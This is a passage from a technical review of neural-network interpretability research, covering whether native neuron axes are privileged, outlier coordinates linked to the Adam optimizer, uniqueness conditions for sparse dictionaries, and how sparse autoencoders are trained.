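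Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled images in which people had labelled almost every pixel, covering 1,197 concepts such as lamps, wheels and colours. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. Then, for each concept, they divided the area shared by the marked and labelled regions by the total area covered by either. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. For example, if a neuron's regions cover 100,000 pixels, lamps cover 50,000 and the overlap is 10,000, the score is 10,000/140,000, or 0.07, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector if no other concept scores higher.

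Bau and colleagues applied this test to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. After a random rotation, the axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. The number fell gradually as they turned the axes from their native position towards the random one. The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could have undone it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeats the full rotation on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and reports a large drop in both.

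The difference in method probably explains the disagreement, because a random direction can easily pass Szegedy and colleagues' test but fail Bau and colleagues'. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations and asked whether they had anything in common. This test is easy to pass, especially with handwritten digits, where there are only ten kinds of image. Bau and colleagues' score also falls when a neuron is active outside the labelled regions or misses parts of them. And because they counted distinct concepts, additional axes that detected the same concept did not raise a layer's count.

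Bau and colleagues' method gives a neuron no credit for detecting something that isn't on the list of concepts. Their result also comes from a layer with an elementwise nonlinearity, where the architecture already favours the native axes, so we can't infer from it what to expect in a residual stream.

### Shared axes in separately trained vision networks

Neurons that match human concepts could still differ from one network to the next. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, were among the first to check this by pairing neurons one to one across separately trained networks. They also looked for single neurons that corresponded to several in another network, and for groups that corresponded to other groups.

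If wide networks converged on the same neurons, we would expect the neurons of two networks to match better as the networks get wider. Other researchers seemed to find support for this, because averaging the weights of two networks after matching their neurons does less damage when the networks are wide. Brown and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-20 image classifiers up to 32 times the standard width and found that the match between paired neurons hardly changed with width. Averaging still did less damage in wider networks when they skipped the matching, or when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, so the averaging result is not evidence that their neurons are more alike.

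In the same study, Brown and colleagues trained a second network that reused the first two blocks of an existing one and started everything else from new random weights. The later neurons of these two networks matched much better than those of independent networks. The researchers suggest that the residual stream carries the basis of the early layers forward and that later layers align with it.

Brown and colleagues concluded that networks don't converge on a single basis, whereas Khosla and Williams found that individual neurons in the deep layers of separately trained vision networks matched better than chance. Both results can be true. Brown and colleagues tested whether training makes neurons more alike by comparing trained networks with untrained ones. A rotation test compares a trained network with rotated copies of itself to see whether the native axes match better than other axes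 with the same geometry. Two trained networks could match worse than two untrained ones and still match better than their rotated copies do.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. They found consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. According to De Varda and colleagues, who took their matching procedure from this work, its later version covers vision networks, audition networks and sensory cortex. In all of these, the native axes match across systems better than randomly rotated axes do, and they are much closer to the optimum than the axes of language models are.

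Networks trained on the same data might share axes because those axes work better. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 180 small image classifiers with an extra objective that either rewarded or penalised similarity to the axes of a reference network. Networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate at every layer tested, and the difference grew with depth. However, the similarity measure also depends on the geometry of the activations, so networks pushed away from the reference may have lost accuracy because their geometry got worse rather than because of their axes.

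### Outlier coordinates

An outlier coordinate is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are far larger than the others. Tim Dettmers reported coordinates up to 20 times larger than any others in large transformers. This was surprising because a feature in a random direction should spread across all the coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates, such a feature would need a norm of more than 700 to put a value of 20 on a typical coordinate.

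Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a value as an outlier if its absolute value was above 6, and found outliers in more coordinates at later layers. The kurtosis was also far above 3. They then examined three possible causes:

- LayerNorm's mean subtraction and separate gains depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain. The model performed just as well, and its extreme values were, if anything, more extreme.
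- Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses digits. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so it doesn't depend on this separation when it runs.
- Limited precision might still matter during training. To test this, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers.

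One of these models used the same rotation at every layer, rotating each layer's output before it entered the stream and reversing the rotation before another layer read it. The layers therefore shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. The second model used a different rotation for every read and write, so no two layers shared axes. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so transformers don't need favoured axes to work.

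In both models, the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared once the activations were rotated back into the layers' own axes. In the model with independent rotations, they were nearly absent even after rotating back, apart from a slight effect in the early layers. The outliers therefore come from how the layers compute and learn, and depend on many layers sharing the same axes.

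### The role of Adam

The axes that the layers share are the ones in which their weights are stored, so Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so its steps depend on the choice of axes.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 0.1). Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, so it moves almost entirely along the first axis. Adam's first step is the same size for both weights, so it points along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.05, 2.19) and Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the original coordinates that step is (1.41, 0). Rotating the axes therefore turns Adam's step by 45 degrees, while plain gradient descent's step stays the same.

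Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam as the probable cause by eliminating other explanations, and couldn't rule out one they had missed. More direct evidence comes from training a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once using gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't favour any axes. The model's excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout the other run. That run took about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so the difference isn't due to one model having learned less.

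This is strong evidence that Adam causes outlier coordinates, although confirming it in a large model would be impractical because the model would have to train for 16 times as long. It doesn't show that Adam gives the coordinates meanings, or the same content in every network. Testing those claims requires the rotation test.

### The rotation test on language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, drawn from six families. Nine were transformers, and the other three were Mamba models, which do not use attention.

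They first used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second copy of itself trained from a different random start. The native score averaged 0.27 and the random score 0.25. These correlations account for about 7% and 6% of the variance, so the native axes' advantage is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. Every pair included Pythia-160M, so a peculiarity of that model could have affected all of them. The second copy had a higher native score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others.

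Human brain responses gave a similar result. The target was brain activity in regions that process language, recorded in two experiments while people read the same sentences. These recordings are noisy, so all the scores are low. Using all the language-responsive locations, the results were:

| Experiment | Random score | Native score | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
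| Second | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments the native axes are about a third of the way from a random rotation to the optimum.

The third kind of target was a set of linguistic labels and ratings, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. Depending on the task, the native axes beat random rotations by an average of 0.018 to 0.054, and did so in 9 to 12 of the 12 models. The optimum was far higher, between 0.58 and 0.78. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each.

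That large gap is weaker evidence against the native axes than its size suggests, because the 16 tasks have only 23 columns between them, while even the smallest models have 768 axes. A fitted rotation can therefore align a separate axis with almost every column and leave the other axes unused. A model whose axes each matched some other meaningful property would also fall far short of this optimum. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because its target has hundreds of columns or more and the optimum was still well above the native score.

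De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear readouts, which predict a label from a weighted sum of the coordinates. In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis along the native axes than along random ones, meaning that the weight was concentrated on fewer coordinates. This helps an interpreter who wants a short list of coordinates to inspect. But the researchers fitted the readouts themselves, so the result doesn't show that the model's later layers use the information in the same way.

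To find out when the advantage arises, they followed pairs of Pythia models of five sizes through training. Before training, the native score exceeded the random score by only 0.003 on average, which could be chance. By the end, the difference was 0.014. The difference grew at every model size, and most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000. So the advantage is mostly learned, and a test on an early checkpoint could easily miss it.

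Contravariance theory predicts shared axes only where the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate, so it doesn't explain this result. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may help explain it. If a residual coordinate receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it may respond to the same things they do, and would then share any tendency they have to recur across networks. Nobody has tested this yet.

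### Nearly random rotations between networks

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, seems to contradict these results. McCann compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models, identical except for their random initial weights and the order of their training data, and concluded that their residual streams differ by an essentially random rotation.

For each pair, McCann ran both models on the same text and calculated the rotation R that brought one model's activations closest to the other's. The rotation recovered much shared structure. At most depths, without the rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant prediction would. With the rotation, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance. But the activations of individual autoencoder features still had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between models.

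Two of McCann's measurements suggest that R is random. The first is R's distance from the identity matrix, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For a random rotation of 512 coordinates, this should be about √(2 × 512), or 32, and the average was 31.99. For the second, McCann compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference.

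However, neither measurement can distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the coordinates. If two models had the same axes in a different order, R would be a permutation matrix. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so the matrix's distance from the identity is about √1,022, or 31.97. Its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly around the unit circle, and would usually pass the same comparison.

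The distance from R to the nearest permutation is more informative, because it would be zero if the models shared all their axes. McCann found an average of 29.6, so even with the best pairing, an axis in one model has an average cosine of only about 0.14 with its partner in the other, or an angle of about 82 degrees. McCann attributes the drop from 32 to 29.6 to the search for the best pairing, since the best of many pairings will be closer than a typical one even for a random rotation.

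The two studies are compatible if we read McCann's result as an approximation. McCann shows that the axes of separately trained models are very far from matching one to one, and de Varda and colleagues agree that the native axes fall well short of the optimum. Their tests also differ in sensitivity. Raising the average cosine between paired axes by 0.01 would reduce the distance to the nearest permutation from 29.6 to only about 29.4. A preference that small is easy to miss without a close comparison to simulated random rotations. The fitted rotation R is also unreliable in directions where the activations hardly vary, and errors there make it look more random than the true relationship between the models.

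The two results conflict if McCann claims that R is exactly a random draw, because the native axes would then have no advantage over rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues found an advantage of 0.009 to 0.017 by the end of training in all five Pythia sizes, including the 70-million-parameter size McCann used. Running the rotation test on all pairs of McCann's nine models would show whether the advantage appears in them too. With an advantage of that size, most of what two models share would still lie in directions not aligned with any single coordinate.

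## Checking whether a sparse decomposition is unique

A sparse decomposition can fail to be unique in two ways. First, an activation vector may have several equally sparse lists of coefficients even when the dictionary is fixed. In the Mercedes-Benz frame, for example, the vector (1, 0) has three lists with two nonzero entries. Second, several dictionaries may fit the same set of activations equally well.

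We start with the easier case, a known dictionary of m unit vectors in d dimensions. A dictionary vector is active if its coefficient isn't zero.

### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, show that a list with fewer than spark/2 nonzero coefficients is the sparsest possible, and that no other list for the same vector is as sparse:

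1. Suppose two different lists x and y give the same vector. Then x − y gives the zero vector.
2. The nonzero entries of x − y therefore belong to linearly dependent vectors, so there are at least as many of them as the spark.
3. An entry of x − y can be nonzero only where x or y is nonzero, so the nonzero entries of x and y together number at least the spark.
4. If x has fewer than half that number, y has more than half.

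In the Mercedes-Benz frame, any two vectors are linearly independent but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. The theorem therefore covers lists with fewer than 1.5 nonzero entries, meaning one active vector. The three lists for (1, 0) show that it couldn't be extended to two active vectors.

In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1, and a dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. A dictionary with two parallel vectors has a spark of only 2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique decomposition even with one active vector.

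*New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (Zhang and Ge, 2024) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all dictionaries. Checking every set of ten vectors from a dictionary of 65,536 would take about 4 × 10^41 checks. The spark also doesn't account for vectors that are almost dependent. Two vectors 1 degree apart are independent, but we saw that a little noise can change their coefficients enormously.

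### Coherence and ℓ¹ recovery

The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different vectors in it. It is easy to compute, and it limits how the dictionary vectors can cancel. Let e be a nonzero list of coefficients that gives the zero vector, and let T be the sum of its absolute values. Taking the inner product of that zero vector with the jth dictionary vector shows that e_j must cancel the contributions of all the other terms. Each of those is at most μ times its coefficient, so

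|e_j| ≤ μ(T − |e_j|), and therefore |e_j| ≤ T μ/(1 + μ)

No single coefficient can carry more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the total. Two results follow:

- The list e needs at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero entries to make up the total, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Any list with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries is therefore the unique sparsest one.
- Suppose x has k nonzero entries, with k below ½(1 + 1/μ). Then e has less than half of its total in those k places. Adding e to x can reduce the sum of absolute values by at most the part of e in those places, and it raises the sum by the rest of e. So x also has the smallest sum of absolute values of any valid list.

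The second result, due to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen, is the useful one, because searching for the sparsest list is NP-hard in general, while minimising the sum of absolute values, the ℓ¹ norm, is a standard linear programming problem. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that the same bound also guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, succeeds. At each step, this method adds the dictionary vector with the largest reading on what remains unexplained, then refits all the coefficients.

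For the Mercedes-Benz frame, μ is ½, so the bound is 1.5 and again covers one active vector. The cancelling list is (1, 1, 1), and each entry has exactly the maximum share, one third.

The bound improves when the dictionary consists of two orthonormal bases, such as the native axes and a rotated copy. Any list with fewer than 1/μ nonzero entries is then the unique sparsest one. In 4,096 dimensions μ can be as low as 1/64, so the bound covers up to 63 active vectors instead of 32. No nonzero vector can be very sparse in both bases, because it must have at least 2/μ nonzero coordinates across the two, or 128 here.

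### The Welch bound on a large dictionary

An overcomplete dictionary can't have a coherence of zero, and the frame operator shows how low it can go. For unit vectors, the operator's d eigenvalues add up to m, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. That sum of squares also equals the sum of squared inner products over all ordered pairs of dictionary vectors. The m pairs of a vector with itself contribute 1 each, and dividing the rest among the m(m − 1) other pairs gives an average of at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest is at least the average, so

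μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

The Welch bound, a lower limit on the coherence μ, is 0.0151 for 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so ½(1 + 1/μ) is at most 33.6. The coherence guarantee therefore covers at most 33 active vectors for any dictionary of this size.

The guarantee is weaker for actual dictionaries. A set of 65,536 random unit vectors has about two billion pairs, and the largest inner product should be near 0.1, which reduces the guarantee to five active vectors. A single pair with an inner product of 0.9 reduces it to one, even if the two vectors are never active together.

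*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained sparse autoencoder dictionaries often contain a vector and its near opposite. The usual encoders allow only positive coefficients, so a feature that can take either sign needs two vectors.

Requiring the coefficients to be nonnegative can restore uniqueness. Of the three lists of coefficients for (1, 0) in the Mercedes-Benz frame, only (0.58, 0, 1.15) has no negative entry. In one dimension, the vectors 1 and −1 are parallel, but if coefficients are nonnegative and only one feature is active at a time, we can tell which one from the sign of the activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two features in one dimension where, as the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly,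 while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Typical cases

The coherence bound has to hold for every possible combination of active vectors. Bruckstein and colleagues compared it with how well recovery works on average. They drew a random dictionary of 200 vectors in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.424, so the bound covered only one active vector. They then generated 100 random sparse lists for each number of active vectors and tried to recover them. Both ℓ¹ minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit succeeded with up to 26 active vectors.

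For large random Gaussian dictionaries, ℓ¹ minimisation switches rather abruptly from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. When m is much larger than d, the switch comes at about

k = d/(2 log(m/d))

where log is the natural logarithm. For 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions this is about 740 active vectors, over 20 times the worst-case limit. The formula is only an approximation for very redundant dictionaries. For 200 vectors in 100 dimensions it gives 72, but in the experiment the success rate fell steeply between about 30 and 60.

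These results require the dictionary to look random, and the average-case results also require the active vectors to be chosen at random. Neither is likely in a language model, where related features may have similar directions and also occur together. A text about French cooking might activate several food features at once, and those could be the hardest to tell apart. The figure of 740 is therefore optimistic.

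The restricted isometry property, introduced by Candès and Tao, requires every combination of a limited number of dictionary vectors to have nearly the same Euclidean length as its vector of coefficients. If this holds closely enough for combinations of 2k vectors, ℓ¹ minimisation recovers every coefficient vector with k nonzero entries, without assuming that the active dictionary vectors are a random selection. Random dictionaries probably have this property, but a large learned dictionary has too many combinations to check directly.

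Finding the sparse list also takes more than a linear readout. Shi and colleagues report that for a linear map to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow nearly quadratically with the number of active features. Sparse optimisation can work with a number of dimensions that grows linearly, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Unknown dictionaries

An interpreter usually has only the activations. Let X be a matrix whose columns are activation vectors, and suppose X = AS, where the columns of A are the dictionary vectors and each column of S lists the feature strengths, or sources, for one input. For any invertible matrix B,

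X = AS = (AB)(B⁻¹S)

so the dictionary AB with the sources B⁻¹S reproduces the activations exactly. For example, the activation (2, 1) is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it is also 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). If we change the dictionary in this way, we can rewrite every activation to match. More data of the same kind won't help, so any reason to prefer one dictionary has to come from an assumption about A or S.

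Theory about training doesn't remove this ambiguity. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features of their inputs up to a linear map, which sparse coding then has to undo. Their theorem also assumes that the features can be recovered from the activations. When a linear map takes many features to fewer dimensions, this can hold only for a restricted set of combinations of feature strengths, such as sparse ones.

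### Why independent components can't be Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent. Independent sources are uncorrelated, and we can rescale them to have a variance of 1. The matrix B must then be a rotation, since any other invertible map would introduce correlations or change the variances.

If the sources are Gaussian, we can't go further. The joint density of independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1 is proportional to

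exp(−(s_1² + … + s_n²)/2)

If the sources are independent Gaussians with zero mean and equal variance, their joint density depends only on the length of the source vector, which rotation preserves. The rotated sources therefore have the same distribution and are also independent, so we couldn't determine which set generated the data even from infinitely many activations.

Non-Gaussian sources don't have this problem. Suppose two independent sources each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, so the source vectors are the four corners of a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't. The rotation also makes each coordinate more like a Gaussian, raising its kurtosis from 1 to 2. Many ICA methods look for the least Gaussian directions.

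By a classical theorem, independent sources are determined up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian and there are no more sources than dimensions. Neural networks violate the second condition when they use superposition to represent more features than they have dimensions. Their features also aren't all independent, as with "French" and "mentions Paris".

### What sparsity determines

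Sparsity can determine a dictionary even when there are more features than dimensions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that at most k features are active in each data point and that any 2k of the dictionary's vectors are linearly independent (its spark is more than 2k). With enough suitable data, only one dictionary of that size can then explain every data point with at most k vectors, apart from changes to the order and scale of its vectors.

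The proof is easy when k = 1. Every data point is a multiple of one dictionary vector, so the data lie on m separate lines through zero. Even with only one data point per feature, a competing dictionary must have a vector on each line. Since it has only m vectors, it has exactly one per line.

With k = 2, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of features. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in the line of feature 1, so we can still find the individual vectors from where the planes intersect. Hillar and Sommer prove a combinatorial lemma that extends this idea to any k.

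The amount of data these theorems require grows quickly because they need examples of every possible set of k active features. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein needs k + 1 data points per set, or 135 for ten features with two active, but it also assumes that the competing dictionary and its coefficients satisfy similar conditions, which an interpreter can't know in advance. Hillar and Sommer drop that assumption. In their results, 135 points are still enough with probability 1 if the feature strengths are random, while a fixed list of strengths that works for every suitable dictionary requires 4,050 points.

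A realistic sparse autoencoder can't be trained on as many samples as these theorems require. Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 dictionary vectors with 40 active at a time, which allows about 10^96 sets of active vectors, and trained on 512 million tokens. The theorems give sample sizes that are sufficient rather than necessary, so the dictionary could still be unique with far less data, but they don't prove that it is.

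Later results weaken other assumptions. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) shows that some or all of the dictionary vectors can be recovered from noisy data even when the spark condition fails or the assumed dictionary is too large. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions that apply when the number of features is unknown. These conditions still limit how many features each data point can contain and require at least as many data points as features.

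### What nonnegativity determines

Requiring activations to be nonnegative also rules out most rotations. Suppose each neuron in a layer is sometimes active alone, so the activations include a positive multiple of every axis vector. A rotation keeps these vectors perpendicular. If the rotated vectors are also nonnegative, no two of them can share a nonzero coordinate, because their inner product would be positive. Each must therefore lie along a separate axis, so the rotation only reorders the neurons.

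We can rotate activations more freely when the neurons are always active together. For example, if two neurons' joint activations always lie between 30 and 60 degrees from the first neuron's axis, we can rotate them by up to 30 degrees either way without making any activation negative.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) turn this idea into an exact condition for one kind of network. The network has two affine layers and nonnegative hidden neurons, and its output must reproduce its input, X = AS. Training minimises the average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. They prove that in the optimal network each neuron encodes at most one source and every source has at least one neuron if and only if the sources are spread out widely enough.

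Suppose we plot the inputs as points, with one axis per source, after subtracting each source's mean and then flipping the sign of any source that extends further below zero than above it. The condition is that the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, must contain a certain ellipse (an ellipsoid if there are more than two sources) and may touch it only in the directions of the source axes. The shape of the ellipse depends on the minimum and variance of each source, the correlations between sources, the inner products of the columns of A, and the size of the weight penalty.

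For two uncorrelated sources, where A has perpendicular columns of length 1, the ellipse extends along each axis exactly as far as that source's minimum. We can compare two cases:

- The points fill a square with sides from −½ to ½. The ellipse is a circle of radius ½, which fits inside the square and touches it only on the axes. The network recovers the sources.
- The points fill a diamond with corners at −½ and ½ on each axis. The circle again has radius ½, but the sides of the diamond come within 0.35 of the centre, so the circle sticks out. The optimal network mixes the sources.

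The difference comes from how much activity each encoding requires. A neuron that encodes a source must add a constant that cancels the source's minimum to stay nonnegative. Its average squared activity is then the variance plus the square of that minimum, or 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.33 for the square. Rotating by 45 degrees extends the range to ±0.71 and raises the average squared activity to 0.58. For the diamond, the same rotation reduces the range to ±0.35 and the average squared activity from 0.29 to 0.17, so mixing the sources requires less activity.

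Dorrell and colleagues illustrate the general case with two sources and different matrices A. If the columns of A aren't perpendicular, the weight penalty favours aligning the neurons' responses in a similar way, which warps the ellipse. In one dataset, the hull contains the ellipse when the columns are perpendicular, and the trained network separated the sources. When the columns have a negative inner product, the hull no longer contains the ellipse, and the network mixed the sources. In another dataset, the network recovered the sources only when the columns had a certain positive inner product. In both cases, separation depends on whether the sources' extreme values occur in enough combinations, and doesn't require the sources to be independent.

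A second theorem, which does not involve the autoencoder, gives a condition under which permutations are the only rotations that keep a nonnegative layer nonnegative. The neurons' responses must be spread widely enough around at least one ellipse from a certain family. Dorrell and colleagues have proved that this condition is sufficient and suspect that it is also necessary.

These are strong reasons to take individual neurons seriously in a layer whose activations are nonnegative, but they apply to few parts of a current language model. ReLU activations are nonnegative, but GELU activations can fall to about −0.17, and gated neurons and residual coordinates can take large values of either sign. The autoencoder theorem also requires the columns of A to be linearly independent, which excludes superposition. Both conditions are often NP-hard to verify.

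### Assumptions to check on real activations

Nelson and colleagues give conditions that an interpreter can at least partly measure. They prove that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same distribution have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients if their reconstruction error is low, vectors that are active together are distinct enough, and the sets of active vectors vary enough. With the checks suggested by the other theorems, this gives the following list:

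- Few features are active at once. We can fit dictionaries with different limits on the number of active vectors and plot the reconstruction error. If the data really have at most k active features, the error should level off near zero once the limit reaches k. A slow, steady decline suggests that no such k exists. We can also compare k with the coherence bound. For 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions, the bound covers at most 15 active vectors, so the 40 that Nelson and colleagues used have no worst-case guarantee with any dictionary.
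- The reconstruction error is small. If the true list has k nonzero entries and both it and the sparsest list we find reproduce the activation to within δ, Bruckstein and colleagues show that the squared distance between the two lists is at most 4δ²/(1 − μ(2k − 1)), provided k is below the coherence bound. Even with μ = 0, the lists could be 2δ apart. On a layer of Pythia-160M, a standard sparse autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.166 for activations of length 1. That is a typical δ of about 0.41, so the lists could differ by 0.81, which is nearly the length of the activation itself.
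- Vectors that are active together are distinct. Nelson and colleagues take the 2k vectors with the largest coefficients before the encoder discards any, and compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. These would all be 1 if the vectors were perpendicular. The mean squared deviation from 1 was 0.183 on Pythia-160M, compared with about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. Adding a penalty for this deviation during training reduced it to 0.114.
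- Features occur in varied combinations. If two features always occur together, with strengths that vary separately, the data reveal only the plane they span, and any two independent vectors in that plane explain the data equally well. If their ratio is also fixed, only one combined direction is visible. A table of how often each pair of dictionary vectors is active together, and how often each is active alone, shows where this could be happening.
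- There are enough examples of each feature. A corpus can have far more tokens than features and still contain a rare feature only a few times, always in the same context.
- The signs match the theorem. Results for nonnegative activity require a layer whose activations never fall below zero. For results based on coherence, we should look for near-opposite vectors in the dictionary, and consider merging each pair into one vector whose coefficient can have either sign.
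- Activations are sums of feature directions. Features that lie on curves break this assumption, since a dictionary can only approximate a curve with flat pieces. The theorem might then guarantee that two training runs find the same pieces, but it wouldn't make each piece a separate feature of the network.

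## Fitting a learned dictionary and testing whether it is stable

To read features in superposition, researchers have to fit a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions, usually by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Nobody can fully check whether a large language model meets the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, so researchers also train several dictionaries and see whether they agree.

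### Why try more vectors than dimensions

The main argument for large dictionaries comes from the toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022, including the network that arranged five features as a pentagon. These models compress a list x of feature strengths into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. With 20 features and five dimensions, the network represented only the five most important features when all 20 were always present. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other regular shapes. Without the ReLU, it represented only five, however rare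 the features were.

An opposite pair, with directions 1 and −1, works perfectly when only one of its features is present, because ReLU removes the negative reading. If both are present, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network outputs (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both. But if each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, both are present only 1% of the time.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain the regular shapes with the frame operator F = WWᵀ. Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a Mercedes-Benz frame in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. F stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2. The share of a dimension that feature i occupies is

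D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

which is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for each in the pair. The five shares add up to 3, so the features use all the space available.

The shares add up to at most the number of dimensions. They reach that total only if each feature lies within a single eigenspace of F, a subspace that F stretches by one factor. The features in an eigenspace then form a tight frame for it, because the other features are perpendicular to it and contribute nothing there. Ivanov and colleagues use this to classify the shapes in the toy models. F also doesn't depend on the order of the features, so we can find the two groups from it even if we shuffle the columns of W. We couldn't separate them this way if both groups had the same eigenvalue, as two triangles in perpendicular planes would.

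A list of five dictionary vectors omits this grouping. The omission may not matter if two unrelated features share dimensions only to save space. But Ivanov and colleagues point to the days of the week, where the shared geometry seems to encode their cyclic order.

The toy models use synthetic, independent features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

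### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns its dictionary in the following steps:

1. Collect activation vectors h from one place in the network, typically for hundreds of millions of tokens.
2. Compute the coefficients z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). This is the encoder. The nonlinearity σ sets most coefficients to zero and usually keeps the rest positive.
3. Rebuild the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. This is the decoder, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary vectors.
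4. Adjust all the weights and biases to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ z_i, where α sets the price of using large coefficients.

A latent is a dictionary vector together with its row of encoder weights. Training keeps the dictionary vectors at length 1, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller.

As a small example, the three vectors of the Mercedes-Benz frame can serve as both encoder rows and decoder columns, with zero biases and ReLU as σ. ReLU then sets the two negative readings of each frame vector to zero, which leaves the vector's sparse list, such as (1, 0, 0) for f_1. No linear rule could produce the sparse lists of all three vectors.

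The ℓ¹ penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. If an activation is exactly 2 times one dictionary vector and α = 0.4, the loss is (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is smallest at z = 1.8. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents instead. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each token, and BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets anything below it to zero. Many SAEs also need an extra loss term to revive latents that have stopped activating.

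The interpreter must choose the width (the number of latents) and the sparsity before training. For example, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used 65,536 latents for a residual stream of 2,304 coordinates, and trained versions averaging 20 to 320 active latents per token. Increasing either number reduces the reconstruction error, so the error doesn't identify a correct setting.

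### What happens when the activations are rotated

Nothing built into an SAE favors the native axes. Suppose we rotate every activation by Q, and replace W_dec with QW_dec, b_dec with Qb_dec and W_enc with W_enc Qᵀ. The encoder now computes W_enc QᵀQh, which is W_enc h, so the coefficients stay the same. The reconstruction becomes Qĥ, which is as far from Qh as ĥ was from h. Every SAE for the original activations therefore has a rotated counterpart with the same loss, and the counterpart of the best SAE is the best one for the rotated activations.

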